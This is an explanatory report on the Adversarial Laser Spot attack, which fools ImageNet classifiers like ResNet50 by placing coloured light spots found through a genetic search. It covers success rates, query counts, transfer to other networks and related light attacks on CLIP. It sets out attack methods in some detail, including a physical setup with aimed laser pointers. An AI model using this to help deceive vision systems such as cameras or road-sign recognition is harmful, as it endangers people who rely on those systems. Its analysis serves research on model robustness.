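# Adversarial laser spots: fooling ImageNet classifiers with small points of light

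## What does it mean to attack an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "quail". An adversarial laser spot is a small disc of coloured light that an attacker draws into a photograph, or shines on a real object with a laser pointer, so that the classifier gives the object the wrong label. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, called AdvLS for short, in *Adversarial Laser Spot*. In one example, they used software to add a few coloured dots to a photograph of a quail that the classifier had labelled correctly. A person still sees a quail, but the classifier's answer changed to "peacock" for one arrangement of dots and to "mosquito net" for another.

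### The classifier and its thousand labels

A colour photograph reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. ResNet50, the model that Hu and colleagues attacked, takes a square of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. After a long chain of arithmetic the model arrives at 1,000 raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, one for each label it knows. A last step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

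$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

These are the confidence scores, and the model outputs the label with the highest one. There is no label for "none of these" or "a quail with something odd on it". The scores for the 1,000 labels always add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score for "quail" raises the total for the others. A label can win with a low score, such as 0.31 for "peacock" against 0.30 for "quail".

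The labels come from ImageNet, a collection of 14,197,122 photographs that its makers had sorted under 21,841 concepts by August 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of an annual competition that began in 2010 chose 1,000 of these concepts so that none contained another. They gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check what was in them. Each photograph has exactly one true label. The set has 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. In papers on adversarial attacks, "ImageNet" usually refers to this subset.

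*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet50 in December 2015. Researchers had found that adding layers to a network could make it less accurate, even on the images it had trained on. In the paper's tests, a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. He, Zhang and colleagues addressed this by adding shortcut connections. A block of layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input and then adds the input back, so its output is $F(x) + x$. The block then only has to learn a correction to its input. Where no correction is useful, $F(x)$ can shrink to almost zero, and the input passes through nearly unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. ResNet50 also uses shortcuts, has 50 layers, and needs 3.8 billion multiply-add operations per image.

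Six ResNets of different depths, combined into one system, won the 2015 competition. The correct label was missing from the system's five best guesses on only 3.57% of the test images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) estimates that a trained human misses about 5% on the same task, and the talk of "superhuman" image recognition comes from this comparison. ResNet50 alone did slightly worse than the human estimate. Its best error rates in the original paper were 5.25% with five guesses and 20.74% with one.

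ResNet50 is a middling model by current standards. PyTorch's *resnet50* page offers two versions for download, both with 25,557,032 parameters. One classifies 76.13% of the validation images correctly, and the other, trained with a newer recipe, 80.858%. *MAPS* (2026) compares vision models and places the older version between AlexNet, the competition's 2012 winner, at 56.52%, and the more recent ConvNeXt-Base, at 84.06%. Hu and colleagues chose ResNet50 because an earlier attack with light, the Adversarial Laser Beam (AdvLB), had used it. That is a sensible reason, since it lets readers compare the two attacks, but a success against ResNet50 is mostly evidence about networks of its generation.

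### Adversarial examples

Write $x$ for the clean image, meaning the photograph before the attacker has changed anything, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the classifier. An adversarial example is a changed image $x_{adv}$ for which

$$f(x_{adv}) \neq f(x) = y, \qquad \lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert < \epsilon$$

The classifier must label the clean image correctly, since otherwise the attacker has no correct prediction to change. The second condition limits the change to the image. The double bars stand for some measure of distance between two images, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. Without this limit, replacing the quail with a photograph of a real peacock would count as a successful attack.

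There are several ways to measure the distance between two images. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255. Under that limit, an attack can change all 150,528 values in an image by up to four steps each on a scale of 255, and a person would have trouble seeing any difference.

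Laser dots fit this scheme badly because a bright green disc leaves most of the picture alone but changes the pixels under it by a lot. Hu and colleagues include the limit $\epsilon$ in their definition but give it no value, and they concede at the end of their paper that nobody can yet quantify a perturbation in the physical world. In practice, their attack has to meet a looser requirement, which is that a person should still recognise the object and preferably not notice the dots. Checking this takes human viewers, because a distance between two grids of numbers is a poor substitute for their judgement.

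The idea is older than deep learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The name arrived in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that would give an image a label $l$ of their choosing:

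$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of values in the image, and the last condition keeps every colour value within its allowed range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, they minimised a weighted sum of two penalties, one for the size of the change and one that grows as the model's confidence in the label $l$ falls, and adjusted the weight to find a change that produced the label. They made AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich, Struthio camelus" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, or less than two steps out of 255.

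Random noise does much less damage to a classifier's accuracy than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits. With random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and attributes the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their input, which lets many tiny changes add up.

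### Goals, knowledge and scores

The ostriches came from a targeted attack, in which the attacker needs one particular label. AdvLS is untargeted, so any wrong label will do. This is much easier, since 999 of the 1,000 labels count as success, and some of them are very close to the right one. The list on the Hugging Face card has separate entries for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, and "peacock" comes directly before "quail" because the numbering follows a dictionary of related concepts. Changing "quail" to "peacock" therefore counts the same as the much stranger mistake of changing it to "mosquito net".

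Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which are used to work out how to change each input value to make the answer worse. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the model returns confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the winning label. AdvLS is score-based, using ResNet50's label and confidence scores but no gradients.

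In the original paper, Hu and colleagues call their direct attack on ResNet50 "white-box" and use "black-box" only for tests of the finished images on other models. By the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, the direct attack is also black-box, and the rest of this report uses the word in that sense.

An attacker without gradients has to learn by trial and error. Each run of the target model on a candidate image is a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of a black-box attack's efficiency. This number matters most when the model belongs to someone else, who may charge for each image, limit the number of queries or notice a stream of nearly identical pictures. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. AdvLS needed an average of 237.6 with randomly coloured dots.

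The attack success rate is the share of tested images that the model gets wrong under attack. Researchers normally count only images that the model got right beforehand:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{images with } f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x_{adv}) \neq y}{\text{images with } f(x) = y}$$

Hu and colleagues followed this practice and drew 1,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, so their success rate of 75.8% for randomly coloured dots means that the attack fooled the classifier on 758 of them. Papers on defences tend to report the model's accuracy under attack over all images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. If a model classifies 76% of clean photographs correctly and an attack succeeds on 75.8% of those, its accuracy under attack is about 18%, assuming that the dots do not accidentally correct any earlier mistakes.

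So far every dot has been simulated, meaning that software draws the light into the image and the result goes straight into the model. Hu and colleagues call this a "digital" test. In a physical test, real light falls on a real object and a camera takes the picture. The attacker then loses control over much of what the model receives, because distance, viewing angle, daylight and the camera itself all alter the image. A high success rate in simulation is therefore little more than a reason to try a physical test.

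The remaining term is transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model other than the one it was made for. (Hu and colleagues call it "migration".) Transfer lets an attacker get around the query problem by building the example on a substitute model and then using it on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues were surprised to find this effect, and their results show that it can be uneven. Between two small digit-reading networks that differed only in the width of their layers, 20.3% of the examples made for the wider network fooled the narrower one, compared with 6.6% in the other direction.

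Adversarial images now transfer to commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that perturbed images made using only publicly available models misled closed models from several companies. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received a picture of a woman next to its perturbed copy and insisted that they showed two different people.

### What the attacker has to reach

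Attacks on image classifiers fall into three families according to the access they require. One is pixel perturbation, which changes the numbers in an image file, usually by a small amount across all the pixels. The attacker needs access to the file at some point between the camera and the model. Someone who uploads a picture to a website has that access, unlike someone standing in front of a security camera.

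Printed patches require access to the object, or at least to the space right beside it. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes them as small patterns that attackers print as posters or stickers and place on the target. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Adversarial Example in Physical World* points out that, with a patch, the changed image also doesn't have to stay close to the original. The patch completely covers part of the scene with whatever pattern works.

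An attacker who uses light needs only a line of sight to the object. The attacker changes how the object is lit from a distance, "without direct physical contact", as *CAPAA* (2025), a paper on projector attacks, puts it. Once the light is off, no trace remains on the object. AdvLS is one of these attacks and uses only ten laser pointers, each on its own tripod.

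## What is an adversarial laser spot, and how is the attack built?

An AdvLS attack begins with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. A program draws a few coloured discs on a copy of the photograph, submits the copy to the classifier and reads the confidence score for the correct label. It repeats this with other arrangements of discs until the label changes. To fool a camera, the attacker then aims laser pointers at the real object so that the light falls where the program drew the discs.

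### Five numbers per spot

Hu and colleagues define a laser spot by its centre and its colour:

$$\theta(L, C), \qquad L = (m, n), \qquad C = (r, g, b)$$

Here $m$ is the horizontal coordinate of the centre and $n$ the vertical one, both in pixels. The colour consists of red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255. All spots are circular. An attack uses a group of spots, $G_\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_i)$.

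In simulation, a spot can have any colour, and the groups contained 10 to 50 spots. In the physical tests, Hu and colleagues used only green, $(0, 255, 0)$, because of practical limits. Each physical spot therefore has two free numbers, its coordinates. An attack with ten laser pointers has 20 free numbers, while a pixel perturbation of the same image can have 150,528.

Twenty numbers still allow far too many arrangements to check one by one. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 possible spot centres, and ten identical spots can occupy them in roughly $3 \times 10^{40}$ ways. The attacker needs a method that finds a good arrangement after a few hundred tries.

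The definition leaves out the disc's radius and brightness. A program needs both to draw a disc, so Hu and colleagues must have chosen values, but the paper doesn't state them. The omission is odd because two of the same researchers included both properties in a very similar attack. In *Adversarial Neon Beam*, Hu and Tiliwalidi (2022) describe a circle of light by its centre, colour, radius $R$ and intensity $I$. They let the intensity range from 0.1 to 0.9 in simulation and from 0.2 to 0.6 with real lamps. They also point out that the radius in the image depends on the camera's distance, so the attacker should set it from a photograph of the actual scene.

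The number of spots alone is a poor guide to how much of the photograph AdvLS changes, because the radius also matters a great deal. On a 224 by 224 image, a disc with a radius of 5 pixels covers about 79 pixels, and ten such discs cover 1.6% of the picture. With a radius of 20 pixels, ten discs cover 25% if none of them overlap. Hu and Tiliwalidi used that larger radius in one simulated test, with 100 beams at the lowest intensity. At this image size, the combined area of those beams would be 2.5 times the area of the picture.

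### Merging the spots with the photograph

A function $S$ draws the group of spots onto the clean image $X$:

$$X_{adv} = S(X, G_\theta)$$

Hu and colleagues describe $S$ only as "a simple linear image fusion method". At least two rules fit that phrase. A program can add the colour of the light to the colour of the pixel and cut off anything above 255, or it can mix the two colours in fixed proportions, as if laying a translucent green sticker over the photograph:

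$$\text{addition: } \min(X + C,\ 255) \qquad\qquad \text{blend: } (1 - a)X + aC$$

In the blend, $a$ is the opacity of the sticker, between 0 and 1.

If a pure green spot falls on a brown pixel, $(120, 90, 60)$, adding the colors gives $(120, 345, 60)$, which becomes $(120, 255, 60)$ because no channel can exceed 255. Blending them with $a = 0.5$ gives about $(60, 173, 30)$. Both results look green, but blending also halves the red and blue.

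Real light can't do this. A laser sends extra light to the object, which reflects some of it into the camera, and the red light that the object already reflected is still there. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), which describes an attack with a projector, expresses the relation for a pixel $x$ as

$$g(x) = V^{(x)} z(x) + b^{(x)}$$

where $g$ is the colour that the camera records, $z$ is the light from the projector, $V$ is a matrix that describes how the projector's colours mix in the camera's three channels, and $b$ is an offset. When the projector sends no light, $z$ is zero and the camera records $b$. Switching it on adds to $b$ and takes nothing away. A phone with automatic exposure complicates matters somewhat, because it may darken the whole picture when a bright spot appears, but it has no way to darken only the red inside the disc.

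The two rules differ most on pale surfaces. In this table, the colours other than the brown are also invented examples:

| Clean pixel | Green added, then clipped | Half-and-half blend |
|---|---|---|
| Brown (120, 90, 60) | (120, 255, 60) | (60, 173, 30) |
| Nearly white (240, 240, 240) | (240, 255, 240) | (120, 248, 120) |
| Nearly black (10, 10, 10) | (10, 255, 10) | (5, 133, 5) |

On the nearly white pixel, the added spot almost disappears because the green channel is already close to its maximum. The blend produces a strong green there by removing red and blue. If AdvLS used the blend, some of its successful simulated images would contain spots that no laser pointer could reproduce.

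Hu and colleagues probably add the laser light to the clean image, though they never write out the formula. The evidence is their phrase "linear image fusion", which also appears in *Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced AdvLB and on which they modelled their tests. That paper follows the phrase with a formula in which the attacked image is the clean image plus the layer of laser light, clipped to the valid range.

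A blend does make sense for some physical attacks. In *Adversarial Color Film*, Hu and Shi (2022) hold a sheet of tinted film in front of the camera lens and call the film's opacity its intensity. Film blocks light, so a simulation of it should darken some channels.

Addition is still only a rough model of a laser. The matrix $V$ in the projector equation varies from pixel to pixel because surfaces reflect light differently. The red paint of a stop sign absorbs much of the green light, so a green laser adds less there than on grey metal. The simple sum leaves out the surface, so a full-strength green spot adds 255 to the green channel of every pixel it covers.

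For the physical attack, Hu and colleagues add a function $l$ that keeps the spots on the object:

$$X_{adv} = S(X, l(G_\theta))$$

Without $l$, the program might place a spot on the sky behind a road sign, where a laser pointer has nothing to hit. The laser-spot paper doesn't explain how $l$ works. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (Hu and Shi, 2022), which describes an attack with reflected light, uses a mask for the same purpose. The mask is a map of the pixels that belong to the object. A mask would work here too, although someone would still have to decide how to treat a spot whose centre lies on the object but whose edge extends past it.

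### What the search minimises

With the drawing step in place, the attack becomes an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{G_\theta} f_Y\big(S(X, l(G_\theta))\big)$$

Here, $f_Y$ is the classifier's confidence score for the correct label $Y$ after a group of spots is drawn onto the clean image, only on the object. The "arg min" is the group of spots that makes this score as low as possible.

A low score for the correct label is a useful guide, but the attack succeeds only when another label scores highest. An image that scores only 0.20 for "quail" still fails if no other label scores more than 0.15. The program therefore checks the top-scoring label separately and stops as soon as it is wrong, without trying to find the lowest possible score for the correct label.

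Stopping early saves queries, but the arrangement it finds may fool the classifier by only a small margin, so a small error in aiming a pointer could make the attack fail. Similar attacks guard against such errors. Hu and Tiliwalidi accept an arrangement only if it still works after small changes to the position, radius, intensity and colour of the beams. Duan and colleagues run their search on a batch of rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the photograph to find a range of beam angles that work. The AdvLS algorithm has no such step, which is surprising for an attack meant to work outside the computer.

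Neither the objective nor the algorithm includes the size limit $\epsilon$ from the definition of an adversarial example. The search does nothing to hide the spots, such as favouring smaller changes or placing spots in the grass rather than on the quail's head. The number of spots and their unstated radius do limit the change, but the attacker sets both by hand.

### The genetic algorithm

Since AdvLS doesn't use gradients, it has no direct way to tell in which direction to move a spot. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland modelled on natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions, here groups of spots, and improves it over several generations:

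1. The program creates a population of random candidates. The attacker chooses its size, which the pseudocode calls *Seed*.
2. It draws each candidate onto the clean image and queries the classifier. If the label is wrong, it outputs that candidate and stops.
3. If every candidate fails, it ranks them by the score for the correct label and replaces the worst tenth with copies of the best tenth.
4. It pairs up candidates and lets them exchange parts, with a probability of 0.7. This is crossover.
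5. It makes random changes, with a probability of 0.1. This is mutation.
6. It returns to the second step with the new population, up to a maximum number of rounds called *Step*.

Hu and colleagues call the score for the correct label a candidate's "fitness", which is confusing because the best candidates have the lowest fitness.

The program stores each candidate as a string of "genes" so that it can exchange and alter parts. Hu and colleagues say only that they encode the spots randomly at the start, but Hu and Shi give an example for their coloured film. They use 26 binary digits, eight for each colour channel and two for the intensity. The string 10010111, 00011001, 01011101, 10 stands for the colour $(151, 25, 93)$ at an intensity of 0.5. If AdvLS works the same way, eight digits would be enough for each coordinate in a 224 by 224 image, so a green spot would take 16 digits and a group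 of ten would take 160. Mutation could then fine-tune a spot's position by flipping the last digit of a coordinate, which moves the spot by one pixel, or move it to a new region by flipping the first digit, which moves it by 128 pixels, more than half the width of the image.

The paper doesn't say whether the mutation rate of 0.1 is the chance that a candidate undergoes a single change or the chance that each binary digit flips. Both conventions exist. Under the first, nine in ten candidates pass through this step unchanged. Under the second, a group of ten green spots would undergo 16 flips per generation on average, and almost no good arrangement would survive intact. The paper also gives no values for *Seed* and *Step*, whose product is the largest number of queries the attack can make on an image.

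AdvLS replaces the worst tenth of its candidates with copies of the best tenth. For the coloured film and the reflected light, Hu and Shi also discard the worst tenth, but they replace it with new random candidates and argue that this widens the search. Copying the best tenth puts more effort into arrangements that already look promising, but the population may fill up with near-copies of one mediocre solution. Hu and colleagues go too far when they say that a genetic algorithm avoids such dead ends. Crossover and mutation make it easier to escape from them, but don't guarantee that the search will find the best arrangement or even a successful one.

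Duan and colleagues instead used a greedy search with random restarts for AdvLB. *Embodied Laser Attack* (2023) argues that the performance and running time of both kinds of search are hard to control when the scene is changing, so it uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose the laser's settings. The objection is fair for a sign seen from a moving car, but the search is unlikely to be the slow part of AdvLS, since someone still has to aim the pointers.

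### One generation by hand

A toy example with invented scores shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the photograph shows a quail and the population has four candidates, each with two green spots.

| Candidate | Centres of the two spots | Score for "quail" | Winning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (40, 60) and (180, 90) | 0.62 | quail |
| B | (110, 100) and (30, 200) | 0.48 | quail |
| C | (120, 130) and (95, 70) | 0.35 | quail |
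| D | (10, 15) and (210, 20) | 0.81 | quail |

The program has used four queries, and the classifier was right each time. Candidate C has done the most damage and D the least. A tenth of four candidates is less than one, so the toy version replaces only D, with a copy of C.

For crossover, the program pairs A with C and B with D. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair and swaps spots between the two candidates if the number is below 0.7. The number for the first pair is 0.83, so A and C stay as they are. The number for the second pair is 0.41, so B and D swap their second spots. B now has spots at (110, 100) and (95, 70), a combination no candidate had before. D has spots at (120, 130) and (30, 200).

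Mutation then alters one digit in candidate A. The horizontal coordinate of its first spot is 40, or 00101000 in binary. Flipping the second digit gives 01101000, which is 104, so the spot moves 64 pixels sideways.

| Candidate | Centres of the two spots | Score for "quail" | Winning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (104, 60) and (180, 90) | 0.55 | quail |
| B | (110, 100) and (95, 70) | 0.27 | peacock (0.33) |
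| C | (120, 130) and (95, 70) | no query | – |
| D | (120, 130) and (30, 200) | no query | – |

The program scores A, which has improved but still fails. It then scores B, gets the label "peacock" and stops, having used a total of six queries. It never tests D, which might have done better. In a physical attack, the program would output B's two pairs of coordinates, and the attacker would aim two green pointers so that their spots appeared at those positions in the camera's picture.

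The example was set up to need a second generation, but a real run may end in the first. The first population consists entirely of random arrangements, and if one of them fools the classifier, the program stops before any selection, crossover or mutation. In that case, the search has only guessed at random. This happens more often with a larger population or a weaker classifier.

### Random spots or evolved ones?

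It isn't clear that the simulated tests used the genetic algorithm. In their description of the method, Hu and colleagues generate digital adversarial examples from random laser spots, and for the physical tests they optimise the spots with the genetic algorithm before switching on the pointers. But in their overview of the attack, the genetic algorithm produces the digital examples too. *Adversarial Neon Beam* supports the first description, since Hu and Tiliwalidi use random beams in simulation there and a search guided by the model's scores in the physical tests.

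If the spots were random, the simulated success rates measure how often repeated guessing works, and the query averages are the average numbers of guesses. ResNet50 would then look more fragile, because random spots would be enough to fool it, and the results would provide no evidence that the genetic algorithm helps. Hu and colleagues write that their experiments show that the selection rule and the two rates are efficient, but the experiments they report vary the number and colour of the spots and never compare the genetic search with random placement.

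*Adversarial Catoptric Light* compares random placement with the genetic algorithm, using polygons of coloured light drawn onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With triangles, Hu and Shi fooled ResNet50 on 61.9% of the images by random placement and on 70.3% with the genetic algorithm, averaged over nine levels of intensity. The relative gain was largest at the lowest intensity, where the success rate rose from 12.5% to 22.6%. At the highest, it rose from 92.8% to 96.8%. At one middle level, random placement did slightly better, at 71.2% against 69.8%. The table lists no query counts, so the two methods may not have had the same number of tries. Ten or more small spots can also be arranged in many more ways than a single triangle, so the search could improve more on random placement with spots. Still, in these results most of the success came from the light itself, and the genetic algorithm added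 about eight percentage points.

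## How often do simulated laser spots fool ImageNet classifiers, and why?

In simulation, laser spots fooled ResNet50 on 75.8% to 87.7% of the test photographs, depending on the colour of the light. Hu and colleagues drew 10 to 50 spots onto each of their 1,000 photographs, first in random colours and then in only red, only green and only blue:

| Colour of spots | Success rate | Photographs still classified correctly | Average queries |
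|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.8% | 242 | 237.6 |
| Red | 82.6% | 174 | 204.9 |
| Green | 87.7% | 123 | 143.0 |
| Blue | 78.7% | 213 | 241.3 |

With 1,000 photographs, chance can shift a success rate by two or three percentage points either way, so green's 5.1-point lead over red is probably real, but blue's 2.9-point lead over random colours may not be.

Random colours did worst, which is odd because a search that can pick any colour can also pick green. With unlimited tries, it should do at least as well as a search restricted to green. But 30 randomly coloured spots will almost never all be green, and the search evidently stopped long before it found anything as good. The 75.8% therefore partly depends on how long the search ran, and with more tries the same kind of spots would presumably have fooled the network more often.

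Hu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the number of spots, from 10 to 50, for each photograph. If the program started with 10 and added more only after failing, many successful attacks may have needed very few. If it picked the number at random, a typical attacked image had about 30.

### The number and colour of the spots

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues varied the number of spots from 5 to 100 in steps of five. Fifteen spots fooled ResNet50 on about half of the photographs, and 35 spots fooled it on about 70%. They say the naked eye can hardly detect 15 spots, but they judged this from example images and didn't test it with viewers. The claim also depends on the spots' radius, which they don't report. Fifteen discs with a radius of 20 pixels would be easy to see.

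The number of arrangements they tried per photograph is missing too, and it could change the result completely. Suppose that a random arrangement of spots has a probability $p$ of fooling the network on some photograph. After $n$ independent tries, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, at least one of 50 tries succeeds 39% of the time, and at least one of 500 succeeds 99% of the time. A 50% success rate could therefore come from a few tries with fairly harmful spots or many tries with nearly harmless ones.

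Hu and colleagues conclude from this test that blue spots are the most effective, and they note that this agrees with De and Pedersen's 2021 work on colour and robustness. But in Hu and colleagues' main results, green beat blue by nine points and needed about 100 fewer queries, a conflict they don't mention. Both results could be right if the two tests allowed different numbers of tries, because the colour that does best on the first try may not do best after several hundred. Somebody may also have mislabelled a colour in one of the tests.

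### Fewer queries at a lower success rate

Hu and colleagues concede that AdvLS succeeds less often in simulation than AdvLB, which draws a single line of laser light, but they call AdvLS more efficient. Duan and colleagues reported that AdvLB had a success rate of 95.1% and used an average of 834 queries. With randomly coloured spots, AdvLS had a success rate of 75.8% and used an average of 237.6 queries. This comparison doesn't show that AdvLS has the better search, because stopping an attack early avoids the extra queries that the hardest photographs would need, which lowers both the average query count and the success rate.

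Suppose a search needs 50 queries to fool the classifier on each of 700 photographs and 3,000 queries on each of another 200, and never succeeds on the last 100. An attacker who stops after 500 queries per photograph gets a success rate of 70% and an average of 50 queries per success. An attacker who allows 3,000 queries gets 90% and an average of about 706. The second attacker looks about 14 times less efficient, although both ran the same program.

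AdvLB's own results follow this pattern. Duan and colleagues measured the success rate for different numbers of random restarts:

| Restarts | AdvLB success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.8% |
| 50 | 89.6% |
| 100 | 92.2% |
| 200 | 95.1% |

With a single restart, AdvLB's success rate was already within sampling error of that of AdvLS with random colours. The other 199 restarts raised it by 22.3 points, and they must account for a large part of the 834 queries. Duan and colleagues don't give the average number of queries for one restart, so we can't tell which attack needed fewer at a success rate of about 75%. They also found that one fixed beam, drawn on every photograph without any search, could reach 58.9%, which is high for one query per image.

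It isn't clear whether the average query counts include failures. If they do, each failed photograph counts as the full budget $B$. For random colours, this gives $0.242B \leq 237.6$, so $B$ was at most about 980 queries. The same calculation for AdvLB gives a maximum of about 17,000. If the averages cover only successes, they set no upper limit on the budgets.

A fair comparison would plot success against the query budget. Let $q_i$ be the number of queries an attack needs to break photograph $i$, counted as infinite if it never does. With $N$ photographs, the success rate at a budget of $b$ queries is

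$$S(b) = \frac{\text{number of photographs with } q_i \leq b}{N}$$

If one attack has the higher $S(b)$ at every budget, it is more efficient. If the curves cross, which attack is more efficient depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Both attacks would have to run on the same photographs, and they should change a similar amount of each picture, because 50 large discs are a stronger attack than one thin line regardless of how good the search is. Anyone who reruns the two attacks can plot these curves by saving the query count for each image.

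### Transfer to seven other networks

Hu and colleagues then tested seven other networks on the simulated images that had fooled ResNet50. Their error rates ranged from 31.5%, for Inception v3 on images with green spots, to 97.2%, for AlexNet on images with red or blue spots.

These shares need to be corrected for mistakes the other networks make even without the spots. Hu and colleagues selected photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly, but they didn't check whether the other networks had too. If AlexNet calls a clean photograph of a quail a partridge, it will probably get the attacked version wrong as well, and the image counts as a successful transfer even though the spots didn't cause the error.

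Clean accuracy gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that a network misreads a share $e$ of the clean photographs and gets all of those wrong again under attack. If $T$ is the reported transfer rate, the rate among photographs that the network first got right is

$$\frac{T - e}{1 - e}$$

The table applies this formula to the random colours. The accuracies on all ImageNet validation images come from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*. Hu and colleagues don't specify which DenseNet they used, so using the 121-layer version is an assumption.

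| Network | Clean accuracy | Random | Red | Green | Blue | Random, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 46.0% | 46.9% | 31.5% | 65.4% | 30% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 55.0% | 81.3% | 47% |
| DenseNet | 74.4% | 64.6% | 67.2% | 54.5% | 75.7% | 52% |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 81.3% | 82.0% | 83.2% | 88.3% | 74% |
| ResNet101 | 77.4% | 82.7% | 75.3% | 73.7% | 90.7% | 78% |
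| MobileNet | 71.9% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 96.2% | 89% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 93% |

The correction is rough. Photographs that ResNet50 gets right are easier than average, so the other networks probably misread fewer of them than their overall accuracy suggests. But photographs that a few spots can spoil may be harder than average. AlexNet's overall accuracy is 56.5% and ResNet50's is 76.1%, so even if ResNet50 gets every photograph right that AlexNet does, AlexNet misreads at least 26% of the photographs ResNet50 gets right, without any spots.

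The correction hardly changes the result for AlexNet, the least accurate network, because almost everything fooled it. The correction matters most where transfer was weak. For green spots and Inception v3, for example, it lowers the rate from 31.5% to about 11%.

More accurate networks weren't always more resistant. Inception v3 and ResNet101 classify clean photographs about equally well, but randomly coloured spots transferred to ResNet101 almost twice as often. ResNet101 is a deeper version of the network originally attacked, so the two probably share many weaknesses. GoogLeNet, an earlier member of the Inception family, also resisted the spots better than VGG19 and MobileNet, which are more accurate.

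Green spots were the most successful against ResNet50 but transferred worst to five of the seven networks. Blue spots transferred best to all seven, tying with red on AlexNet. Selection may be part of the reason, since green spots fooled ResNet50 on more photographs, including harder ones that the other networks might still classify correctly. It can't explain all of it, because the set of images with random colours was the smallest of the four and still transferred less well than blue. If the images all came from the main test, blue spots fooled both ResNet50 and Inception v3 on 515 of the original 1,000 photographs, and green spots did so on only 276. Blue is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can't query the target, at least in simulation.

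The test also lacks a control with fresh random spots, which would help show whether the two networks share a weakness or AlexNet has trouble with damaged pictures in general. If 30 spots in any position fool AlexNet nine times out of ten, trying the image on ResNet50 first makes little difference.

### Vision transformers and other recent models

All eight networks in these tests are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information across the tokens. No published study appears to have tested laser spots on a vision transformer.

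The nearest test is in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026). The second author, Chengyin Hu, is also the first author of the AdvLS paper. They drew one triangle of coloured light instead of many discs. Nine numbers described its position, size, colour and corners, and they used a genetic algorithm to search for the best triangle. They attacked four versions of CLIP, all of which use a vision transformer to process the image. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and it classifies a photograph by comparing it with the text of each possible label and picking the closest match.

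Zhao and colleagues tested 300 photographs with a list of 80 labels. The last column converts the fall in accuracy into a success rate, on the assumption that the light corrected no earlier mistakes:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 29% | 70% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 23% | 77% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 36% | 63% |
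| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 11% | 88% |

These rates are close to those of AdvLS against ResNet50, although the triangle was small. Zhao and colleagues limited the radius of the circle around it to a fifth of the image's shorter side, so it could cover at most about 5% of a square picture. Their search was also long, with 50 candidates and up to 200 generations, or up to about 10,000 queries per photograph. An older attack that imitates natural spots of light lowered accuracy by no more than three percentage points on the same photographs. Small patches of light are evidently not enough by themselves to fool these models, and their shape, colour and position matter a great deal.

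In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) fooled convolutional networks on more than 99% of images with a single coloured shape, but their tests differ too much from those of Zhao and colleagues to show that transformers are harder to fool. Wang and colleagues let the shape's radius grow to half the image's shorter side and its opacity to 0.7, while Zhao and colleagues fixed the opacity at 0.5. The ImageNet networks also had 1,000 labels to confuse instead of 80.

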